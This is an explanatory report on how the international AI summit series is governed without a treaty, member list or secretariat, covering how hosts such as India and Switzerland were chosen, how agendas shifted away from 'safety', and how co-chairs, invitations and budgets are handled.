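# How the AI summit series is run without a treaty or secretariat

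## What is the AI summit series, and what does it lack?

The AI summit series is a set of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. A different government hosts each meeting. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have hosted so far, Switzerland will follow in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced a summit for 2028. Heads of state, ministers, company executives, researchers and civil society groups attend, and many of the governments endorse a joint text.

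The series started with a narrow subject. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* says the British hosts wanted to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries could reduce them together. "Frontier AI", or "advanced AI", means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. Later hosts widened the subject and changed the name accordingly. The table shows the number of months between opening days.

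| Official name | Dates | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Months since previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit 2023 (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | None named | – |
| AI Seoul Summit 2024 | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | United Kingdom | 6.6 |
| AI Action Summit (Paris) | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India | 8.7 |
| India-AI Impact Summit 2026 (New Delhi) | 16–20 February 2026 | India | None named | 12.2 |
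| Geneva AI Summit 2027 | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | UAE, by its own announcement | 16.2 |

The gap between summits has grown every time, from under seven months to sixteen, and no rule sets it. Even for a past summit, two arms of the Indian government give different dates. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) dates the event from 16 to 20 February, with the leaders' plenary on the 19th. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* gives 18 and 19 February.

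The co-chair column is less certain. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Sources differ on the UAE's role in Geneva. The Emirati outlet Al Jundi reported that the UAE would co-host in 2027, while Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* used "co-chair" for the same role. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke in New Delhi only of collaborating with the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The official Swiss notice of 14 August, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), names no partner.

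Bletchley produced a declaration on AI safety, a plan for governments to test new models before release, and support for a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). For Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement, company safety commitments, and an agreement to link national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models). Paris produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, a public-interest AI platform, a plan for observatories on AI and jobs, and more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. New Delhi produced a declaration that points to a set of voluntary platforms and guides, and investment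 pledges that *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put at $200 billion.

### What a treaty-based conference has underneath it

Like the AI summits, the yearly UN climate conferences move from country to country, and they draw about 25,000 people on average. But they are held under a treaty, which settles most of the questions that an AI summit host has to decide alone.

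The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds the decisive condition that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. A charter is an especially solemn instrument, typically the founding treaty of an organisation, such as the UN Charter of 1945. It sets out the organisation's purpose, its organs and how they take decisions. The climate talks have no document called a charter, but the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) serves the same function.

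The convention defines who its members are. The United Nations opened it for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, but a state that signs becomes a member only once it ratifies, which means depositing a formal instrument of consent with the UN Secretary-General. After three years it may leave, on one year's notice. The resulting member list makes voting possible because it establishes who holds a vote, and each member state has one. Parties adopt amendments by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting. They must receive the proposed text at least six months before the meeting, so the host cannot introduce an amendment without warning.

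The convention also creates a secretariat, a permanent office that serves the members during and between their meetings. Under Article 8 in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the office arranges the sessions, compiles and passes on the reports that governments submit, helps developing countries prepare theirs, and coordinates with other international bodies. About 450 people now do this work from Bonn for 198 Parties, according to UNFCCC's *About the secretariat*. They stay on when the host country changes. UNFCCC's short history of the office describes its main task as getting delegates to the right place at the right time with the right documents, all discussing the same agenda item.

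### Meetings first, and no organisation afterwards

The AI summits have no treaty, charter, member list or secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo informed by a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described a series that meets "without a formal framework" and picks its hosts ad hoc. Eighteen months and two summits later, in a follow-up under the same main title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) give much the same description in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, which focuses on civil society groups' access.

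ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives a more hopeful reading, in which the summits were moving from ad hoc gatherings towards "a more structured, recurring process". The summits do recur, but the added structure is less evident, and the two assessments from 2026, which take the New Delhi summit into account, count against it.

The host's own civil service takes the place of a secretariat. In India the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave overall policy direction, and the national IndiaAI Mission shaped the themes. The Press Information Bureau credits these bodies with "institutional continuity", but it means continuity with India's existing national programmes, which is of little use to Switzerland as a host. France brought together a steering committee of about thirty countries and international institutions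 to advise on the Paris summit. Switzerland has appointed a delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, who previously ran the physics laboratory CERN. Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government, and the officials around them do most of the negotiating of texts. They rely on whatever team the host has put together, because the series has no equivalent of the Bonn office that supports climate negotiators.

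The series also has no member list. Governments attend because the host invites them, and the closest thing to a list of participants is the list of governments that endorsed the latest text. That list can change after a summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 endorsers the day after the summit closed, while the list published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, most likely because a few governments joined late. Under a treaty, the depositary (the official who keeps the instruments of consent) would have a record of when each government joined.

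The AI summit series began with a conference, whereas the climate talks had a secretariat and a treaty before their first Conference of the Parties. Climate negotiations opened in 1991 with a secretariat of about fifteen people already at work. Governments adopted the convention in 1992, it came into force in 1994, and the first Conference of the Parties met in Berlin in 1995. The only provision for a series of AI summits was in the British chair's summary, which mentioned "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. The chair's statement did not bind the next two hosts, and neither kept the name.

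After four summits, there is still no founding text. The five meetings form a series chiefly because successive hosts have presented them as one. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* said Seoul would "build on the legacy" of Bletchley, the French foreign ministry tied Paris to both, and the Swiss call Geneva the fifth summit. The New Delhi Declaration, however, mentions no earlier or later summit and sets up no body to carry work from one to the next.

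The reversed order did make the process faster. The climate process took about four years from the opening of negotiations to its first conference, while the AI series held three summits in a little over fifteen months. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues also think the looseness helped attract governments, because each host could shape the event to its own priorities and no government had to give up autonomy to attend. But they caution that the determination of particular leaders in London and Paris may explain the early turnout just as well.

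### Why a declaration is not a treaty

Every summit so far has ended with a declaration, which is a political text. The Canadian Department of Justice defines a declaration in this sense as a generally non-binding instrument that sets out international principles and may carry political or moral force. Newspapers often write that countries "signed" the declaration, which makes it sound like a treaty.

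Whether a declaration is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, and one has to read the text to find out. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to signal that they are stating aspirations, not taking on obligations. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

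The New Delhi declaration is clearly non-binding. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages, has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and founds no organisation. One of the initiatives is called a charter, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but the declaration describes it as "a voluntary and non-binding framework", and the endorsing governments only "take note of" it.

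A political commitment can still influence governments, because they dislike being seen to ignore what their leaders endorsed in public. In Seoul, the programme for the leaders' session set aside time for updates on the promises made at Bletchley. But the hosts chose to include those updates, and they asked only "a limited number of participants" to give one. A host that would rather not raise the last summit's promises can leave them off the agenda. Under the climate convention, by contrast, the treaty itself requires countries to report. The richer countries listed in an annex had six months from the convention's entry into force to send in a first account of their policies, and the secretariat must make such accounts public.

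### What each host has to settle again

The series has no standing rules, so each host has much to decide. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that, some months after the New Delhi summit, officials from the Swiss communications office told an online meeting of civil society groups that the format, date and scope of the Geneva summit were all undecided. By mid-August they had fixed the dates, the venue and a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

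Each summit first needs a government to volunteer as host. Switzerland's turn became certain only in New Delhi, sixteen months before the event. The British and French governments were free to choose their guests, and CSIS counted about 30 countries at Bletchley and more than 100 in Paris. The agenda also varies by host. Britain set five objectives, four of them about the safety of frontier AI. France had five themes, among them the future of work and culture. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or areas of cooperation, and Switzerland has announced two priorities.

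Hickok and colleagues found no mechanism for tracking whether anyone delivers on a summit's commitments before the next summit begins. The summit documents are kept wherever a government happened to publish them. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts from the Korean summit and lists the British government's website as the place they were first published.

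## Who decides where the next summit is held?

The summit series has no rule for choosing its hosts. Swiss officials who spent much of 2025 trying to host the 2027 summit wrote in an internal paper that "there is no formal process for naming the hosts". They concluded that they needed India's approval because India would host the summit before theirs. Eight weeks before the New Delhi summit, they still did not have it.

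Official announcements show who announced each host and when, but they reveal much less about who chose the host. In the table, notice is the time between the first public announcement and the opening day.

| Summit | Host's name made public | Announced by | Notice in months | Second chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park | British technology secretary | 6.6 | United Kingdom (previous host) |
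| Paris, February 2025 | 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park | British technology secretary | 15.3 | India (next host) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 11 February 2025, Paris | Indian prime minister, then French presidency | 12.2 | None named |
| Geneva, June 2027 | 19 February 2026, New Delhi | Swiss president | 16.0 | UAE (next host), by Emirati accounts |
| UAE, 2028 | 19 February 2026, New Delhi | Swiss president and Indian prime minister's office, then UAE | At least 22 | Not known |

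### Two hosts named at Bletchley

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, named the next two hosts in her opening remarks on the first morning at Bletchley Park, so any choice of hosts had been made before the delegates began their discussions. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) attributes the result to a "consensus on need for sustained international co-operation", but a consensus on holding more summits does not establish who should host them. No published document shows how the British government agreed the choice with South Korea and France.

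The wording of that press release suggests that Britain asked South Korea and France to host. Neither government presented itself as having won the right to do so. South Korea "has agreed to co-host a mini virtual summit" within six months, and a spokesperson for the French presidency said France would be "happy to host the next in person Summit" a year later.

South Korea's role was unclear from the start. Reuters, in The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), reported that the country would host the next global summit, but the British release described it as co-host of a small online meeting. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also called the event a "mini-summit", and another Korea Times report (2023) described its purpose as reviewing progress since Bletchley. The Seoul meeting thus began as an interim check before the next full summit, in France.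 By the following spring, it had a leaders' session, a day of in-person meetings between ministers and a number in the summit series, and Lee was speaking of taking "the baton from the UK".

The governments at Bletchley agreed to meet every six months, with France hosting later in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint (2024). France did not open its summit until February 2025, more than fifteen months after Donelan's announcement. No other government had the authority to hold France to the earlier date, and nobody seems to have tried.

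### India's offer in Paris, and a Swiss one

India became the next host through its role as co-chair of the Paris summit. On 15 January 2025, 26 days before the summit opened, the French minister Clara Chappaz told reporters after a cabinet meeting that it "will be co-chaired with India", according to the AFP report in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). The report does not mention where the summit after Paris would be held.

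On 11 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the audience in the Grand Palais that India would "be happy to host the next AI summit". President Emmanuel Macron's office then confirmed it, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). India had offered to host, and France, as the sitting host, accepted. The Indian government's account, PMIndia's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, leaves out France's confirmation and has Modi simply announcing that India will host.

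The two governments had probably settled the matter earlier. Swiss officials later wrote that they had been in close contact since December 2024 with the Indian officials responsible for the New Delhi summit. If that date is right, India had officials working on its summit two months before Modi offered to host one.

This makes a Swiss offer on the same day hard to explain. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, told journalists at the embassy in Paris that a summit could take place in Geneva in 2026, the year that went to India. The Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris* (2025) confirms that Switzerland had expressed interest in hosting the "next" summit. Rösti may not have known of the Indian plan, or he may have wanted to put Switzerland forward for a later year.

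Switzerland is the only government publicly known to have wanted a particular summit and not got it. It was a weak candidate for 2026, though. Rösti admitted that his government had not yet discussed the idea, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*, and he had no budget for it. India's prime minister, by contrast, was on the stage as co-chair.

India was as flexible about its dates as France had been. That February, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its IT ministry, said the summit would take place "later this year", Odishabytes reported, but it opened the following February.

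### How Switzerland got the 2027 summit

The Swiss bid is the only handover documented by internal papers. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) collects papers that the Swiss departments for communications and for foreign affairs released under the country's freedom of information law. It includes drafts from May and December 2025 addressed to the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss executive. The drafts describe the process from an applicant's point of view, and the departments could still change them. But officials wrote them to inform their own ministers, so they had less reason than a press office to make the process look orderly.

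In the May draft, the departments gave the Federal Council the options of bidding or declining, and recommended bidding. They argued that it was time to signal clearly to India that Switzerland was willing to host. Their reasons included Swiss research, getting smaller Swiss firms to use AI, and the position of Geneva, which they saw as under pressure: UN headquarters wanted to draw digital policy towards New York, American cuts were shrinking international organisations, and other countries, "especially from the Gulf region", were trying to attract those organisations.

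Whether Switzerland could host the summit depended on funding. The departments recommended a summit of ministers, which they expected to cost about 5 million Swiss francs, partly because security for heads of state would add several million more. They had found 2 million in one department's budget and 1.4 million in staff and services from the other. They wrote that the summit could not take place in Switzerland unless the remaining gap of about 2 million was closed by the end of the year.

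On 25 June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council "expressed its intention" to host the 2027 summit and told its departments to work with India. The headline of its statement, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), sounds more definite than the text. Swiss officials said they were discussing the procedural steps towards an official announcement with their Indian counterparts, according to MLex's *Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit* (2025).

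By December, the Swiss departments had reported "certain positive signals" from New Delhi but no official commitment, and they expected an answer only shortly before the summit. Other countries also wanted to host in 2027, according to the December draft, which does not name them. In response, the Swiss pressed India harder and sought talks with governments that supported their candidacy.

The Swiss also helped the Indian organisers. Switzerland co-chaired the working groups for the New Delhi summit and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The draft budget allots 130,000 francs to the "application process to secure the summit in Geneva": 50,000 for a stand at the Indian summit's exhibition, 30,000 for a Swiss event there, 30,000 for travel and 20,000 for Davos. The total budget is nearly 5.4 million francs, including a ten per cent reserve. Before India had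 agreed to a Geneva summit, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs for it, 1.75 million of that in contracts or in writing.

The officials were less certain about who had the power to decide. In May they described an informal process involving "a kind of troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. In December they wrote that by custom the country holding a summit has a say in where the next one goes, but in the next sentence they wrote that India "consequently decides". Their actions best fit the last of these three accounts, in which India decides alone, since they sought an official commitment from India and the drafts record no request to France, the previous host.

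On 28 January 2026 the Federal Council confirmed its intention and announced that funding was secure. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) states, without specifying who would decide, that a "final decision will be taken at the next AI summit in Delhi". Officials seem to have been fairly confident by then, or at least keen to appear so to sponsors. A partnership brochure in the released bundle lists 20 February 2026 as the date of the official announcement.

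At a session of leaders in New Delhi on 19 February, with Modi present, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said that "Switzerland is ready to host the next summit in Geneva", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) goes further, stating that Switzerland "will host" it. Near the end of its account of Modi's meeting with the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, the Indian prime minister's office wrote that Modi "welcomed the initiative of Switzerland" and that the UAE would host the following summit (PMIndia, 2026).

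Modi's government most likely chose Geneva. Swiss officials believed the choice was India's and had been seeking its consent for months, and Parmelin made his announcement only once he was in New Delhi. But no published document records India making the choice, or gives the date of its answer, the other candidates or the reasons for preferring Geneva. There is also no sign that the other governments at the summit voted or gave an opinion. The Swiss officials with most reason to look for a rule on choosing hosts found only a custom, which was at most two summits old.

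### Partner, co-host or co-chair

There are no comparable documents on the choice of the UAE for 2028. It was named in the same session as Switzerland, which gives it at least 22 months' notice, the longest of any host so far. India may have had two strong candidates for 2027 and satisfied both by giving one that year's summit and the other the 2028 summit, with a role in Geneva in the meantime. The Swiss drafts mention rivals, which makes this plausible, but no document identifies the UAE as one of them.

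Accounts differ on what the UAE's role in Geneva will be. The Emirati state news agency wrote that the UAE "will co-chair the Summit alongside the Swiss Confederation" (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026). The Abu Dhabi Media Office more cautiously thanked Switzerland for announcing "its interest in partnering with the UAE to host" the event. Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the UAE "as partner for the Geneva summit" (ThePrint, *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit*, 2026).

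Switzerland has not confirmed even that much in writing. The release of 19 February mentions that Parmelin met the crown prince but does not give the UAE a role in the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), released on 12 August, describes how the government will organise the event. The communications department leads, the foreign and economic departments work with it, and Gianotti, the delegate, coordinates. The document does not mention the UAE. Switzerland has therefore confirmed a partnership, through its president, but not a co-chair. The two governments could still agree on one, because the title has no fixed meaning that would prevent it.

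The co-chair's role varied widely at earlier summits. At Seoul, the United Kingdom shared nearly all the duties. Yoon and Sunak chaired the online leaders' session, and Donelan and Lee chaired the in-person ministers' session the next day, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. In Paris, the co-chair's most visible duty was the opening address, which Macron invited Modi to give. New Delhi had no co-chair, and Switzerland's seat in the working groups was at the level of officials, well below that of leaders.

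The choice of partner has also changed. South Korea shared the chair with the previous host, whereas France shared it with the next host, as Switzerland may do with the UAE. A previous host has an interest in seeing its own summit followed up. The Seoul programme included updates on the Bletchley promises, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that the event had kept up momentum. A future host has more to gain from learning how the work is done, and less reason to press for delivery of promises it did not arrange.

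Co-chairing mainly lets the next host learn how to run a summit. The Swiss brochure gives "to ensure continuity" as the reason for taking part in the Indian preparations. It is harder to judge how much India learned in Paris. If India joined the preparations only when Chappaz announced its role, it had less than four weeks, though the two governments had probably been working together for longer. Experience also does not oblige a government to carry anything forward, and India's declaration a year later mentioned no earlier summit.

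A partner can help the current host present the summit as more than a meeting of rich countries, as Modi did for Macron in Paris. The Swiss departments thought that industrialised states had dominated the first three summits, and that few representatives of the global South had come to Paris, with India the exception. The partner gains standing as well. The Emirati agency said the UAE's two consecutive roles show "international trust in its balanced approach" to AI, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from an arrangement that the other government has called a partnership.

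A previous host can also stay involved without a formal title. In October 2026, Parmelin was again in New Delhi for talks with Modi and called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

### Hosts who put themselves forward

Since Paris, hosts have in effect nominated themselves. An advantage of this practice is that it finds governments that want the job and can pay for it. Switzerland had money, a venue in mind and more than 80 suggestions for topics before India gave its answer. No government that has accepted a summit has so far failed to hold it, though two held theirs later than planned. A host chosen by rota might be less eager. The Swiss drafts show how much of that eagerness comes from domestic interests, and Rösti told journalists that a summit would be "a good thing to position Switzerland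 with its universities and companies".

Of the six hosts up to 2028, three are in Europe and three in Asia. None is in Africa, Latin America or North America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit. The G7, by contrast, rotates its chair in a fixed order. Cost is an obvious obstacle to hosting. The Swiss departments put Britain's spending on Bletchley at about 43 million francs. They could plan to spend much less in Geneva because the city already has conference halls and diplomatic missions, and because they hoped to hold the summit next to a yearly AI conference that the UN's telecommunications agency runs there. Few other governments have a city with these advantages. Even in Geneva, the estimate for the main event had risen to about 6 million francs by August 2026.

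Outsiders cannot tell whether any African or Latin American government has tried to host a summit, because nobody publishes a list of candidates. The rival candidates for 2027 would be the natural place to look, but probably only the Indian and Swiss governments and the rivals themselves know who they were.

Leaving the choice to the sitting host also makes applicants depend on its goodwill. Switzerland staffed India's working groups and paid for a stand at India's exhibition while it waited for India's answer. This is ordinary diplomacy, and nothing suggests that India demanded it. Still, an applicant has little incentive to criticise the current summit's agenda or guest list, even though the next host's criticism would matter more than any other participant's.

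The wait also causes practical problems. The Swiss departments put off planning the content of their summit until after New Delhi, partly because AI was changing so fast and partly to take account of what India's summit produced. Meanwhile, they were raising money without being able to promise sponsors that the event would happen. Under its own May draft, Switzerland would have withdrawn at the end of 2025 if it had not raised the money. India would then have had less than two months before its summit to find another host, and no government was obliged to volunteer.

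## What does the host control?

The host government decides a summit's name, subject, guest list, staff and budget. A week after the Bletchley Park summit, British MPs asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the event for the prime minister, whether the next two summits would also focus on safety. "It will be for the hosts," he replied, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford added that Britain had pitched the meetings to South Korea and France as safety summits and that both had accepted on that basis. Within nine months, France had changed its summit's name and aim.

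### From "Safety" to no adjective at all

South Korea was the first host to drop "Safety" from the summit's name, calling it the "AI Seoul Summit", and the leaders' declaration set innovation and inclusion beside safety. France then added "Action". In July 2024, the presenter of the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) introduced Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, as the leader of "what they're calling an AI Action Summit". According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, Bouverot, an engineer and business leader with a doctorate in AI, said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which she thought held people back. She also thought that the British summit had fallen at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and said there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control.

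The interview took place more than three months before Donald Trump won his second term, so France did not change the name to please his administration. The change still suited Washington. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and added that AI safety had been the summit's title a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*.

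By the end of the Paris summit, people close to the series expected each host to choose its own word for the summit's name. A member of Bouverot's steering committee wrote soon afterwards in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* (2025) that India would hold the next AI Summit "(adjective to be determined)". India chose "Impact", which its organisers presented as a move from political statements to visible results.

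Switzerland has returned to the Korean pattern of a neutral name. Katharina Frey, an adviser on AI at the Swiss foreign ministry, said that "Geneva AI Summit" "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", reveals more about Swiss aims. Rösti told a business forum in Bern in September 2026 that Swiss companies and researchers would mainly supply the innovation, while the state's role fell under trust. He said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). His Swiss audience had an interest in hearing this, and the official documents give more space to international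 cooperation. But Macron also used his summit to attract investment, and the neutral name makes little difference in that respect.

### One subject, five themes, seven working groups

Britain set a narrower agenda than any later host, limiting it to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. Britain left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains that existing international and national processes were better placed to deal with these issues, and that the summit should not duplicate their work.

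The UK government consulted widely about this agenda but does not seem to have put its main objectives up for discussion. It published five objectives on 4 September 2023 as part of what it called an "iterative and consultative process", in the same week that it opened formal talks with other countries. It then held four official workshops, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. At the end of October the wording of the five objectives was unchanged.

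The host had set a narrow subject but interpreted it fairly generously in the sessions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, but Clifford told MPs that there was also one on the risks of integrating AI into society. It opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the person asking was working class.

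France's summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The French foreign ministry said the aim was to establish shared scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI. Each theme had a working group, and the French counted more than 700 participants across the five. Some themes had their own envoy, such as Guillaume Poupard for trusted AI. The organisers promised not to avoid any subject, but the agenda did not mention AI escaping human control, which had been one of Britain's two main concerns. Sessions ran in parallel, so delegates who attended those on safety had to miss others.

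India prepared its summit through working groups organized around seven themes, which it called "chakras", including safe and trusted AI. It shared the chairs of these groups with other governments, including Switzerland's. This gave foreign officials more influence over the groups' proposals than the French system of national envoys did. They probably had little say over which groups existed, since the national IndiaAI Mission had shaped the themes.

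Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has deliberately kept this framework open because the field is changing quickly. It also plans a series of preliminary events, called Road to Geneva, where companies, researchers and civil society groups can comment. In one of the first discussions, about 40 people met in Zurich in April 2026 at the government's invitation to discuss possible objectives, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

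Two priorities this broad leave the host a great deal of discretion. Rösti gave one indication of how he would like to use it in a July 2026 statement that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Participants who come to Geneva hoping for firmer international rules will find that the host's lead minister has already argued against going far with them.

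No host since Britain has made safety the top priority. Safety was one of five themes in Paris and one of seven in New Delhi, and in Geneva it shares a priority with trust and responsibility. The list of themes is a crude measure, though, because a single session can produce more results than a whole theme.

### Who gets an invitation

Britain kept its guest list to about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Clifford attributed this to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The criteria for choosing countries were loose. The government wanted participants who had "already done thinking in this area", and Sunak spoke of the countries most advanced in using AI. By 7 September, only six of the EU's 27 member states reportedly had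 invitations: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain (UKTN, 2023, citing the start-up publication Sifted). The presence of three African governments suggests that the organisers also considered regional balance.

The invitation to China was the most disputed. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and party colleague, wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

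The British invited China but decided which sessions it could attend. Everyone took part on the first day. On the second, Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, while Sunak held another for "like-minded" governments and AI companies. That smaller group agreed that governments would test new models before release. Clifford told MPs that there had been no quarrel with Beijing over this arrangement. He argued that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, that western ones did not serve customers in China, and that the testing was intrusive enough to require governments with a history of security cooperation.

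The companies at Sunak's session were invited from a separate list. Seven of the nine had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer. The British added Elon Musk's company and Mistral, a young French company chosen because it represented open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify). All nine accepted the testing agreement. This was an achievement, but most had already made similar promises, and the host had chosen governments that were close to one another.

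Critics at the time complained about the "narrow cast list" and a preoccupation with hypothetical future risks, according to the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank. The UK government's official list only partly supports these complaints. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for their work on present-day harms, as well as the Centre for AI Safety.

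Participation narrowed at Seoul and then widened in France. The UK government lists 20 governments as participants at Seoul, eight fewer than at Bletchley. China attended again, but Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria were no longer listed. The list does not show whether they declined or were not invited. France then opened its summit to more than 1,000 participants, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment in its AI sector. Hosts will invite different participants depending on whether they mainly want an agreed text or investors, and the series has no rule about which aim should come first.

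### Temporary teams and uneven budgets

Most of the people who run a summit leave when it ends. Sunak appointed two representatives to negotiate for him. One, Clifford, joined the technology department about ten weeks before he appeared before MPs, and was due to leave two days after the hearing to return to his investment firm. The other, Jonathan Black, was at Oxford, on leave from the civil service. When an MP suggested making such a post permanent, Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, said that the department had not yet decided who would lead the work, and that the task would be different in future because "We are not hosting."

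Clifford thought ten weeks of negotiation had probably given Britain the world's best-qualified group of civil servants on international AI questions. If he was right, the next host had the most to gain from their experience, but they worked for the British government.

In France, Bouverot led the preparations and took advice from her steering committee. One member, writing for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, described regular consultations and open calls for ideas. The committee served only that summit. India relied on its IT ministry and the IndiaAI Mission, which made its team less makeshift than the British one but tied it more closely to domestic policy.

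Switzerland has divided the work between two ambassadors and a delegate. The ambassadors, Markus Reubi at the foreign ministry and Thomas Schneider at the communications office, were already running consultations in April 2026. The delegate, Gianotti, joined them in August. The Swiss Federal Council wants her to help shape the summit's position and practical focus, bring in senior participants, and encourage possible initiatives. She has about ten months, four times as long as Clifford had. Her two full terms at CERN also gave her experience running an international body, though the summit, unlike CERN, has no member states or permanent staff.

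Hosts also decide how much to spend. Bletchley cost the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That was roughly 31 million Swiss francs at the time, well below the Swiss departments' estimate of British spending, which may have included police and other ministries. Geneva will cost much less than either figure, although the Swiss estimate of about 6 million francs covers only the main event.

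Part of the money for the Swiss summit comes from outside the federal government. In 2025, when the Swiss Federal Council first announced its interest in hosting, it expected no additional cost to the Confederation because existing budgets, third-party contributions and sponsorship would cover the costs. It has since stipulated that financial contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes".

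This rule is sensible, and because it is public, outsiders can hold the Swiss to it. The press release does not specify who will check compliance. The rule also does not cover the more ordinary way in which sponsors benefit. If the summit's main purpose is to present Switzerland as a good place to invest in AI, a Swiss technology company can get what it wants from the event without influencing the agenda.

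### Where the host's control stops

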